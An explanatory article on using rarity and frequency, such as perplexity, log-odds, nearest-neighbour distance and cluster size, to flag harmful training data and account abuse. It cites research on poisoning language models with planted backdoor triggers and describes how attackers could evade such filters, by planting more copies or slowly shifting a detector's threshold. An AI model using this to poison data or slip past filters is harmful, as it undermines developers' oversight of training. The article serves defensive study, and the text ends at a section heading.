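# Using Frequency to Flag Harmful Training Examples and Model Behaviours

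## What it means to flag something by how often it occurs

A frequency heuristic is a rule that flags an item as possibly harmful because it occurs unusually rarely or unusually often. AI developers apply such rules to training text, to the internal parts of models, to customers' requests and to the results of safety tests. The rules are attractive mostly because they are inexpensive, since a program can count items without interpreting them. Security engineers and banks used the same approach to detect intruders and card fraud long before large language models existed. However, some of the rules now in use make opposite assumptions about whether rare or common items are more likely to be harmful.

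One common rule is to remove the most improbable documents. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, so a developer can use one to rank documents by how improbable they are. The usual score is perplexity, which rises as the text becomes less probable. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), which introduces a family of Polish-language models, discards every document above a chosen perplexity. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a cut-off of 30 for a set of Chinese legal models.

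Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case that calls for the opposite rule, flagging what occurs unusually often. The company, which makes the Claude models, accused three rival laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own systems on them. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic wrote that it "may seem benign on its own", but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The prompt is in fluent business English, so a perplexity filter would very probably have let it through.

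The two rules serve different purposes. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey of methods from many fields, distinguishes noise, which hinders the analyst and holds no interest, from anomalies, which depart from expected behaviour and which the analyst wants to examine. Perplexity filters mostly remove noise. Li and colleagues justify their cut-off by saying that documents above it often contain linguistic noise or fit the training objectives poorly. They make no claim about harm, so a team that also counts such a filter as a safety measure is making a claim that they did not.

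Developers also remove both very common and very unusual examples. The Polish team removes near-duplicates as well as improbable documents. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on code-completion models, drops the 5% of examples with the highest perplexity, where errors are more common, and the 5% with the lowest, which the model can probably handle already.

### Terms for training and for errors

The training corpus is the text from which a model learns. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across billions of words or more. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter stage that uses a smaller set of examples to teach a particular behaviour, such as following instructions. A poisoned example is one that somebody has planted to change what the model learns. Often the aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains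 a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Tests without the trigger therefore do not reveal it. Attackers can poison either stage. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists further targets, including the human feedback that developers use to adjust a model and the outside documents that a model retrieves when answering.

Any filter makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents contains 20 harmful ones, and a filter flags 50 documents, of which 15 are harmful. The 35 harmless documents it flagged are false positives, and the 5 harmful documents it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of harmful items that are flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are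 harmful before any filtering, which is 2% in this example.

### Four ways to measure frequency

Whether something is rare depends on the unit being counted (words, documents, accounts) and the reference set (the data used to define what is ordinary). It also depends on which of four quantities "frequency" refers to, since an item can be rare by one measure and common by another.

A raw count is the number of times something occurs, and a share is that count divided by a total. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of the word "Chinese", which occurs 400 times in a corpus of a million words and so has a share of 0.0004. They add that the word might be very unlikely in some other corpus.

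As a corpus grows, a phrase's share of it can fall even if its count stays the same. In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the poisoned share of their data was more than 20 times smaller. A search for phrases above some fixed share of the corpus could therefore catch the poison in the small corpus and miss it in the large one, though the damage would be much the same.

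Neither quantity works well for whole documents, because nearly every long passage occurs exactly once. Even the entire web, Jurafsky and Martin point out, is too small to give good counts of whole sentences. Developers get round this by asking how probable the text is under a model that has learned from shorter pieces of language. That is what perplexity measures. For a text W of N words,

perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

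To calculate a text's perplexity, we multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each word given the words before it, take one over the result, and then take the Nth root, where N is the number of words. Without the root, long texts would score worse simply for being long.

The textbook's example uses a toy language with three words, red, blue and green, and the text "red red red red blue". Model A gives every word a probability of 1/3, so the perplexity is 3. Model B gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Under model B, the text has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04096 and a perplexity of 1.89. The swapped text, "blue blue blue blue red", has a perplexity of about 6.6 under model B but still 3 under model A, so whether it counts as strange depends on the model as much as on the text.

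Real models differ in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin report that one set of *Wall Street Journal* articles has a perplexity of 962 under a model that ignores context and 109 under a model that uses the two preceding words. A cut-off of 30 is therefore meaningless without naming the scoring model. Li and colleagues used Qwen-3-4B-base. For this reason, the *SynthCoder* team builds a separate filtered corpus for each model family.

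The last quantity is the number of distinct sources or users. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges from approximately 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. The same total would mean something very different if it came from millions of people asking a question or two each. However, the number of accounts can greatly overstate the number of independent actors. In this case, a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

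### Three assumptions behind the rule that rare means harmful

People who flag rare items usually assume that harmful items are rare, that rare items are mostly harmful, and that harmful items differ measurably from harmless ones. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true.

Harmful items are rare in the poisoning experiments just described, where 250 documents sit in a corpus of billions of words. They can be common on a computer network infected by a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Chandola and colleagues note that worm traffic can outnumber normal traffic. Unwanted pages are also common in web text, though most are presumably useless rather than dangerous. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the language model of that name, reports starting with 252.6 billion web documents and keeping 38.7 billion after removing pages that were too short,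 too long, too repetitive or not in English. Anyone who uses the raw crawl as the reference set is therefore judging how unusual a document is by comparing it mostly with pages that would be discarded.

The claim that rare items are mostly harmful is about precision, and it does not follow from harm being rare. If anything, the rarity of harm makes the claim less likely, because the fewer harmful items there are, the more easily harmless oddities outnumber them. The claim is most plausible for programs on a single computer, which make requests to the operating system in characteristic sequences. Chandola and colleagues describe unusual sequences as signs of malicious programs, unauthorised behaviour or policy violations. The claim fails for dialect. Jurafsky and Martin cite tweets in African American English with words such as "finna" (about to), and others in Nigerian Pidgin, whose word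 patterns differ markedly from American English. A model trained on newspapers would score such tweets as improbable, though nothing about them is harmful. The evidence that developers offer for their filters is also too weak to support the claim. The *SynthCoder* team observes that code with very high perplexity tends to contain a higher proportion of errors, but most of that code could still be fine.

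Whether harmful items differ measurably from harmless ones mainly affects recall, the share of harmful items that get flagged. Credit card fraud often shows such differences, because thieves make large payments and quickly buy goods that the owner has never bought. "Clean label" poisoning is designed to avoid them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* defines it as an attack in which each poisoned example must pass a human check that its label is correct. The poisoned examples may still differ from harmless ones, for instance by sharing a trigger phrase, but a score computed for one document at a time may miss this.

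### What the anomaly-detection literature assumes

Chandola and colleagues make the first of these claims explicitly in their 2009 survey. They sort detection methods by how much labelled data each one needs. Unsupervised methods, the most widely applicable, need none. The analyst supplies unlabelled items and the method picks out the odd ones. According to the survey, these methods implicitly assume that normal items are far more frequent than anomalies, and they have a high rate of false alarms when that assumption is false.

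These methods also miss some anomalies. In the survey's example, normal data points form many tight clusters around a circle, and the anomalies lie in the middle. If the anomalies are few and scattered, a method that measures each point's distance to its neighbours will find them. If they form a tight cluster, each has other anomalies as close neighbours, and the method classes them all as normal. The method would therefore miss harmful items if enough of them were similar to one another. For anomalies that occur in bulk, such as worm traffic, the survey recommends methods that learn from examples labelled as normal, or from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous data.

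In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), Gates and Taylor question a premise that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning put forward in 1987: breaking into a system involves abnormal use of it, so abnormal use can reveal break-ins. Denning was writing about single machines, and Gates and Taylor argue that later researchers applied the premise to whole networks almost without checking it. They identify nine assumptions in the network research, three of them about the nature of attacks: that attacks are rare, that attacks are anomalous, and that anomalous activity is malicious.

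Gates and Taylor cited traffic logs from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as evidence that attacks are not rare. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses, producing about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. Gates and Taylor acknowledge that their argument depends on counting scanning, which is a search for machines that respond, as an attack. Someone who counts only successful break-ins could still find attacks rare. The unit of counting matters here too, because the scans dominate the log when measured by connections but came from only 138 machines.

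They argue against the assumption that attacks are anomalous because attackers can adapt their attacks to avoid detection. In one study, researchers found a detector's blind spots and then altered an attack until it fell inside them. That study concerned single machines, so it weakens Denning's premise even in the setting it was meant for.

Gates and Taylor allow that treating anomalies as malicious might be justified on a single system, depending on its software, but on networks they found a long record of innocent anomalies. A 1990 study of one department's network traced the anomalies there to a broadcast storm, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study detected eight classes of anomaly, of which only four (denial-of-service attacks, two kinds of scan, and worms) were even potentially malicious. That figure counts kinds of anomaly rather than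 individual events, so it doesn't give any detector's precision, but it does rule out treating every alert as an attack.

What counts as malicious also depends on who owns the network. File-sharing may break the rules at a military site and be routine at a university, so a detector's precision can differ between the two even if it raises the same alerts. Gates and Taylor's main recommendation is therefore to decide which harmful activities matter, ask what would look unusual about them, and build the detector to find that. They also suggest, half in jest, that detectors should look for legitimate traffic, since it may now be more unusual than malicious traffic.

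### When a burst is abnormal and no single event is

The rules so far score items one at a time, but some harm consists only in a pattern across items. Gates and Taylor extend the usual definition of an anomaly to include a sudden rise in the rate of a sequence of network packets, even if the sequence itself is common. Suppose a server normally receives about 100 password attempts a minute, with a standard deviation of 10. If we score each minute instead of each attempt, a minute with 160 attempts is rare, at six standard deviations above the baseline, even though individual attempts are common.

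Chandola and colleagues call such a group a collective anomaly. One of their examples is a heart trace in which a low reading, normal in itself, lasts too long. Another is a sequence of three computer events (a memory overflow, a remote login and a file transfer) that together make up a typical break-in, though each can occur innocently elsewhere in the log. They distinguish this from a contextual anomaly, which is a single item that is odd only in its setting. For example, a weekly shopping bill of $1,000 is normal for a certain customer at Christmas but suspicious in July.

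Collective anomalies can occur only in data whose items are related by time, sequence or common origin. A filter that scores each document alone discards those relations, and adjusting its threshold cannot recover them. Finding a burst also doesn't establish harm, because a flash crowd, which is a surge of legitimate visitors to one site, can resemble an attack when judged by volume alone. Anthropic used evidence other than volume to attribute the campaigns to particular laboratories: internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

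## Choosing what to count and where to set the cut-off

To build a frequency heuristic, a developer chooses what to count, a reference set, a score, a cut-off and what to do with items beyond it. It makes sense to take these choices in order because a later one can't repair an earlier one. For example, if the score measures the wrong thing, no cut-off will separate harmful items from harmless ones.

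### The unit of counting

Consider the sentence "Turn off the water at the main before you take the old tap apart." Suppose that it comes from a corpus of 10 million documents, with these invented counts:

| Unit of counting | Documents that contain it | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| Its least common word, "tap" | 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Its topic, household plumbing | 4,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

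Suppose a rule flags anything found in fewer than 1 in 10,000 documents. It will flag the sentence if we count exact wording, but not if we count words or topics. If we raise the cut-off to 1 in 1,000, the rule will also flag the sentence when we count topics.

The developer has to choose what to count based on the harm they want to find. Counting exact wording is nearly useless, because almost every long sentence in the corpus is rare and would be flagged. Counting single words flags too little, because it passes anything written in everyday vocabulary, including instructions for breaking into a house. Counting topics is more informative if the developer is worried about a dangerous subject, but it helps little against a planted trigger phrase, which can appear in a document about anything.

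The unit also affects how much of the data looks suspect. Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference*, consider a table in which a random 1% of the entries are wrong. If each row has 102 entries, about 64% of the rows contain at least one wrong entry, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰² ≈ 0.64. Similarly, if a random 1% of sentences were odd and each document had 102 sentences, a filter that discarded every document with any odd sentence would lose most of the corpus to remove that 1%.

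Some harms have no natural unit to count. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, estimated how many false alarms a security team would see on a small computer network that writes a million log entries a day. An average intrusion left traces in about ten entries, so he grouped each day's log into 100,000 "events" of ten entries. He admitted that this "somewhat skirted the issue" of how much data a detector must examine before anyone can say it has missed an intrusion. He thought a more detailed study would use different units for different kinds of intrusion.

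### The reference set

Household plumbing is a fairly rare topic on the web but the main topic of a plumbers' forum, so whether a document about it counts as rare depends on what it is compared with. Chandola and colleagues deal with this by dividing each item's attributes into two kinds. Contextual attributes determine which items it is compared with, and behavioural attributes are what the detector judges. For a document, the language, date and source site could be contextual, and the wording behavioural. The analyst has to specify the context in advance, which Chandola and colleagues warn is not always easy.

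A narrow reference set makes for a fairer comparison. Tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, no longer look unusual when the filter compares them with one another. But narrow sets are small, so their counts are noisier, and harmful items can make up a large part of them. If someone plants 250 documents, they make up 0.0025% of a corpus of 10 million documents but a fifth of a forum with 1,250 posts.

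The developer also has to decide whether the reference set should be the dataset under inspection or a separate, cleaner one. Researchers who test anomaly detectors differ on this. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for finding unusual texts, notes that some earlier tests let the detector learn only from normal examples. *TAD-Bench* itself leaves the anomalies in, at about 3% of each dataset. A developer with a fresh web crawl usually has anomalies in the data too, because nobody has cleaned it yet. Using an encyclopedia as the reference avoids most of the contamination, but then the filter flags whatever is unlike an encyclopedia.

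### A smoothed log-odds ratio

This score finds words that are more common in one corpus than in another. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) explains it through the simpler scores it replaces. The paper compares what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000.

Subtracting one party's share for each word from the other's puts words like "to" and "the" at the top of the list, because the shares of very common words differ most by chance. Dividing the shares instead favours obscure words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby", which seems informative, were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the figure for "April" was 7.4. A word that only one party used has an infinite ratio. Smoothing, which adds a small number to every count, removes the infinities, but obscure words still dominate because a handful of occurrences can produce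 a large ratio by luck.

The remedy is to divide each word's log-odds ratio by its own uncertainty. Let y_A and y_B be the number of times that a word occurs in corpora A and B, let n_A and n_B be the total number of words in each, let α be the amount added to this word's count, and let α₀ be the total added across all words. Then

δ = ln[(y_A + α) / (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α)] − ln[(y_B + α) / (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α)]

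variance of δ ≈ 1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α)

z = δ / √variance

Suppose corpus A is a batch of new web pages and corpus B is a trusted batch, each a million words long, and α is 0.5. "Trowel" occurs 4 times in A and never in B. "Solvent" occurs 60 times in A and 20 times in B. Because the corpora are the same size, δ is almost exactly the log of the ratio of the smoothed counts, which is ln(4.5/0.5) = 2.20 for "trowel" and ln(60.5/20.5) = 1.08 for "solvent". "Trowel" has the higher δ, but its variance is 2.22, compared with 0.065 for "solvent". The z-scores are therefore 1.5 for "trowel" and 4.2 for "solvent", so "solvent" ranks higher and "trowel" falls below the conventional cut-off of 1.96.

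In the Senate speeches, the z-scores brought out words about babies on one side and women's choices on the other, though "the", "of" and "not" still ranked too high. Monroe and colleagues then make α proportional to how common each word is in Senate speeches on all topics, so that a common word needs a bigger difference to stand out. They are sceptical of the more usual fix of ignoring words below a minimum count. For example, a published list of the baby names that best signal educated parents considered only names with at least 10 bearers, and they suspect that the names that made the list had barely more than 10.

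A cut-off of 1.96 is too low for testing a whole vocabulary. With 100,000 words to test, about 5,000 would pass it by chance even if the two corpora came from the same source. The score also ignores word order, so it misses harmful text written in ordinary words, such as our burglary instructions. And it adds up a word's occurrences across the whole corpus, so 60 documents that each contain "solvent" once look the same as one document that contains it 60 times. Counting the documents that contain the word, instead of its occurrences, separates these two cases.

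### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

To score whole texts by meaning, developers usually start with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers. We can treat this list as a position in space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. A text's score is its distance to the k-th nearest text in the reference set, so a text with a large score has fewer than k others near it.

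In the example from Chandola and colleagues, this kind of score missed a tight cluster of anomalies. The value of k determines how large a cluster must be for the score to miss it. If k is 5, a harmful document with three near-copies still gets a high score, because its fifth-nearest neighbour is not one of the copies. To catch a tight group of 250 documents, a developer must set k to at least 250, but the filter then also flags every harmless topic with fewer than about 250 documents.

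Cao and colleagues report results that look like this failure. They use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal text, so 0.5 is chance. On 4,969 text messages, 144 of them spam, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of only 0.32 with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 0.17 with another, meaning that spam usually scored as less anomalous than real messages. With the first model, a detector that ignores neighbours and measures how extreme each coordinate is reached 0.88. Cao and colleagues found that spam messages form compact clusters, so a small k would be enough to explain the low AUROCs.

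The detectors did poorly on hate speech and offensive language for a different reason. The harmful texts were scattered among the normal ones, so the AUROC rarely exceeded 0.6 with any combination of embedding and detector. An email full of misspelt drug names sat at the edge of the embedding space, but a short tweet calling the members of a movement racist sat in the middle because its language was similar to that of the tweets around it. The choice of embedding can matter as much as the choice of detector. In *Text-ADBench* (2025), another comparison of detectors, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score on text-message spam ranged from 0.53 to 0.95 depending on the embedding.

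### Cluster size

A developer who expects harmful items to come in groups can measure the size of each group. The usual procedure is to embed the texts, join any two closer than a chosen distance, and count the members of each cluster. The filter can then flag the smallest clusters, the largest, or both.

Cluster sizes depend heavily on the joining distance. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents that look like advice on fixing taps. With a long joining distance, they merge with the 4,000 genuine plumbing documents into one large cluster that doesn't stand out. With a very short one, each planted document that differs slightly from the rest becomes a cluster of one. So do most genuine documents, including those in the long tail, the many kinds of example that each occur only a few times in a dataset. At an intermediate distance, the planted documents may form a cluster of 250, but a rule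 that flags clusters with fewer than 10 members or more than 10,000 will still miss it. This score works best when the developer has some idea of how many copies it takes to cause the harm.

### Masking, swamping and drift

Harmful items in the reference set change the standard they are compared against. Masking occurs when they shift that standard towards themselves and so hide one another from the filter. Suppose ten harmless documents have scores of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, and the filter flags anything more than two standard deviations from the mean. If we add one harmful document with a score of 30, the mean rises to 11.8 and the standard deviation to 5.8. The filter flags the harmful document because it is 3.1 standard deviations from the mean. If we add three such documents instead, the mean rises to 14.6 and the standard deviation to 8.5, so each is only 1.8 standard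 deviations from the mean and the filter misses all three.

In the simulations in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), masking was also a bigger problem when the extreme values were densely clustered, and tests built from robust statistics suffered from it less. The median is a simple robust statistic. In the example with three harmful documents, the median is still 10 and the median distance from it is 1, so a score of 30 is 20 times that distance from the median. This protection fails once harmful items are the majority. Centofanti and colleagues state that, in regression, every method that protects against bad rows needs at least half of the rows to be clean. Planted documents will not make up half of a web crawl, but they might make up half of a small forum or a narrow topic.

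Swamping is the reverse error, in which harmful items make harmless ones look strange. It happens easily when a filter scores items in blocks. Suppose a website has nine pages with a score of 10 and one with a score of 200. Its average is 29, so a rule that discards sites averaging above 20 removes nine ordinary pages because of one bad one. In the 2015 simulations, swamping was pervasive in tests that evaluated a block of values together, even when the data contained only one large outlier.

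Ordinary material also changes over time, which is called drift. A reference set from early 2019 contains nothing about COVID-19, so every document about the pandemic would look rare against it. Updating the reference set regularly helps, but attackers can exploit the updates. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of ways to score anomalies, describes an attacker who knows that a detector adjusts its own threshold. The attacker feeds it false data that stays just inside the accepted range, which gradually widens that range until the real attack counts as normal. One precaution is to keep an old, vetted reference set alongside the current one. Items that are rare by the old set and ordinary by the new one will mostly be about recent events, but somebody should look at a sample of them.

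### When rarity is evidence of harm

Even a score that measures rarity perfectly may say nothing about harm. Let H mean that a document is harmful, and let R mean that it is rare enough for the filter to flag. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

The left side is the odds that a flagged document is harmful. The first factor on the right is the odds that any document is harmful before the filter runs. The second is the probability that a harmful document is rare, divided by the probability that a harmless one is. If the second factor is 1, a flagged document is no more likely to be harmful than any other. If it is below 1, rare documents are less likely than average to be harmful, as might happen in a corpus where most of the harm is mass-produced spam. Rarity is evidence of harm only if the second factor is above 1. If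 harmful documents make up a small share of the corpus, that only lowers the first factor.

Suppose a corpus of 10 million documents contains 250 harmful ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 planted documents were enough for an attack to work at every corpus size tested. A filter that flags the rarest 1% flags 100,000 documents. If these include 80% of the harmful documents, the filter catches 200, and its precision is 200 out of 100,000, or 0.2%. The base rate was 0.0025%, so harmful documents are 80 times more common in the flagged set than in the corpus. But 499 of every 500 flags are wrong, which readers may not realise if they are given only the eightyfold figure.

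Enrichment equals recall divided by the share of documents flagged, here 0.8/0.01 = 80. Recall cannot exceed 1, so a filter that flags 1% of a corpus can achieve at most a hundredfold enrichment. Even if it caught all 250 harmful documents, its precision would be only 0.25%.

If harmful documents are no rarer than others, the filter catches 1% of them, or about 2.5. It still flags 100,000 documents, so the developer can't tell from the flags which of the two cases holds. The 80% is an assumption, and a developer has to check it by planting known examples and counting how many the filter finds.

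### Setting the cut-off

A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. The table continues the example with invented but plausible numbers of harmful documents caught.

| Share flagged | Documents flagged | Harmful documents caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300,000 | 225 | 0.075% | 90% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 125 | 1.25% | 50% |
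| 0.0025% | 250 | 25 | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row flags exactly as many documents as are harmful, which is a common way to set a cut-off. In *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022) write that detection methods need a threshold that makes the share of flagged items equal to the expected share of anomalies, but that "there are no good methods" for estimating that share.

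A wrong guess can make the filter flag far too many documents or too few. Cao and colleagues use 3% in their tests, but they set that figure themselves by removing most of the anomalies from existing datasets. A developer who borrowed it for our corpus would be guessing 1,200 times too high (top row of the table). With a guess of 0.001%, which is too low, the filter would flag only 100 documents and couldn't catch more than 40% of the harmful ones, however good its ranking.

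Perini and colleagues propose estimating the share of anomalous items by combining the scores of several detectors. Across 22 datasets, the detectors performed better with thresholds set from these estimates than with several alternatives. However, the method estimates how many items are anomalous, and many anomalous documents in a web crawl are harmless. It would be safer to set the cut-off by how many flags the developer can act on, and then measure recall at that cut-off.

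### What happens to a flagged item

How much low precision matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. If a person reviewed the rarest 1% at one document a minute, they would find about one harmful document per eight-hour day and need more than 200 days to finish.

Axelsson made the corresponding argument about intrusion alarms. He assumed two intrusions a day among his 100,000 events, which is close to the rate of 2.5 in 100,000 in our corpus. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 events, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Recall makes little difference, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-alarm rate reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. He concluded that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses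 false alarms. Research on operators of industrial plants also led him to think that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Our document filter falls far short of that standard because it flags about 1 harmless document in 100.

Some of the evidence behind Axelsson's figures is weak. He called his own base rate subjective, and he found only one theoretically well-founded evaluation of anomaly detectors, in which the false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. He also conceded that an intruder who takes over a legitimate user's account may leave traces in many events. In that case, a security team could count accounts instead of events, which would raise the base rate and make precision easier to achieve.

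In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson ask why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for computer networks but operators used so few. One reason they give is the harm that errors do. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be serious, while a shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. They also point to how much normal traffic varies, the shortage of good training data and the difficulty of testing a detector. Another reason is what they call the semantic gap, meaning that a detector flags something as unusual but the operator still has to work out what it means. Much like Gates and Taylor, they advise developers to define the threat first and keep the task narrow.

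The semantic gap applies to text in much the same way, since a high rarity score doesn't identify what is wrong with a document. False alarms are less of a problem if the developer deletes the flagged documents without reading them. Out of 10 million documents, this removes 99,800 harmless ones and 200 of the 250 harmful ones, leaving 50 harmful documents. In the main experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 100 planted documents failed to create a backdoor, so a filter with 0.2% precision might well have stopped that attack. An attacker who expected the filter could plant 1,250 documents, of which about 250 would survive. The harmless deletions may also fall mostly on one dialect or subject, which would do more damage than losing a random 1% of the documents.

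If a developer used the same filter on customers instead of web pages and closed every account it flagged, 499 of every 500 people who lost their accounts would have done nothing wrong. A flag that weak can justify a closer look at an account, but the developer would need much better evidence before closing it.

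## Removing rare text from a training corpus

Perplexity filtering keeps the documents whose perplexity falls in a chosen range and removes the rest. The developer trains or picks a reference model, uses it to score every document, sorts the documents by score and divides them into bands. They then train a new model on one or more bands and compare it with a model trained on everything. This last step takes the most compute because each band needs its own training run, so published comparisons tend to use small models.

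What a perplexity score measures depends on the reference model. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perplexed by Perplexity* that scores from a model trained on a curated corpus measure whether a document resembles that corpus, while scores from a model trained on a sample of the data being scored measure something closer to the document's difficulty. In their experiments, they split each dataset at random, train a small reference model on one part and score the other. The split matters because a model gives misleadingly low perplexity to text it has trained on.

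### CCNet

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) built large training corpora in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using Wikipedia as the standard of good text. Their program removes repeated paragraphs, identifies each page's language and measures the page's perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia in that language. The model predicts each piece of a word from only the four before it, which makes it fast enough to run on billions of pages. For each of 48 languages, they split the pages by perplexity into three equal parts, called the head, the middle and the tail.

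Embeddings of single words were trained on each part of the corpus and tested on analogies. In English they scored 77.9% when trained on the head, 74.2% on the middle and 62.0% on the tail. In Polish the scores were 65.3%, 62.8% and 59.9%, so the drop from head to tail was only 5.4 points, compared with 15.9 in English.

Even so, Wenzek and colleagues did not delete the tail. It contained keyword lists, but also conversational blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, and they thought some of this could be useful for specific applications. Others who used the pipeline did remove the tail. For example, *CCMatrix* (2019), which searches the web for pairs of sentences that translate each other, kept only documents with low perplexity.

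### Which band to keep

Later experiments with larger models favoured text from the middle of the perplexity range over the head. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with 7.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a 2022 crawl that rule-based filters had already cleaned. They kept the lowest, middle or highest 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% by perplexity and trained a new model on each selection. The lowest-perplexity text gave the worst models. The best models came from the middle of the range when the text was scored by the largest reference model, which had 52 billion parameters. Keeping the middle half improved perplexity on unseen text by 0.97% compared with no deletion, and keeping the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%.

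Those gains are small. When Marion and colleagues moved from 124-million-parameter models to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even random deletion sometimes beat training on the full corpus. Deleting text by perplexity still beat random deletion at every size, but comparing it with no deletion probably overstates how much the perplexity score contributes.

Ankner and colleagues tested their models on 33 sets of questions, adjusting the scores so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means every answer is right. They used two corpora. The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, legal text and code, while about 81% of Dolma is web pages. These are the average scores for models with a billion parameters:

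| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

Keeping the highest-perplexity text, which a conventional perplexity filter would delete first, worked best on the Pile. Keeping the middle half by perplexity worked best on Dolma but was slightly worse than no deletion on the Pile. With models of three billion parameters, the best band for each corpus gained 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma.

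How well a filter appears to work also depends on how the trained model is tested. Ankner and colleagues found that their best filter for the Pile worsened perplexity on unseen text from 7.83 to 8.51, even though the question scores improved. Marion and colleagues relied mainly on perplexity, so the bands in their experiment might have ranked differently on another test.

The three studies disagree partly because they started from different data. Wenzek and colleagues scored pages straight from the web, where a high score often meant a list of keywords. Marion and colleagues had already removed much of that material, and the Pile's compilers had chosen its sources by hand. Once the obvious rubbish is gone, high-scoring text is more likely to be difficult than broken. *SynthCoder* trims 5% from each end, which fits these results better than deleting only from the top. However, the results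 don't show that a mild upper cut-off does damage, because Marion and colleagues removed at least 30% of the corpus when they deleted text only from the top.

### Cheaper filters, or none

Scoring a whole corpus with a neural model is slow. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model with token counts. It computes each token's share of the corpus and filters documents by the mean and standard deviation of their tokens' shares. It reports the highest average score across 20 tests, in less than a thousandth of the time perplexity filtering takes. The method ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a document from a scrambled copy.

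Even scrambled text may be worth keeping if there is enough computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, none of which used perplexity. Three applied a single rule (English text only, little repetition, or at least two common English words) and two were full cleaning pipelines, the stricter of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample when trained for long enough. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with their words in random order. These documents improved the final performance of the 330-million-parameter model, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as real text.

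They estimate that a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat one of the standard pipelines at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. The estimate is very rough, because their largest sample was 10 billion tokens and the full crawl is 24,000 times larger.

Developers with less computing power have good reason to keep filtering. In experiments on German text, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, high-quality subset consistently beat one pass over a larger, less filtered mixture. This is consistent with the results of Mohri and colleagues, who found that unfiltered text did better only with large models and long training. The results of Ankner and colleagues also fit, at least on Dolma, where the benefit of filtering fell from 1.51 points to 0.84 when they trained for five times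 as long, but on the Pile the benefit hardly changed.

All these experiments measure how capable the resulting model is, and none of them tests whether filtering makes it less likely to do harm.

### What high perplexity picks up

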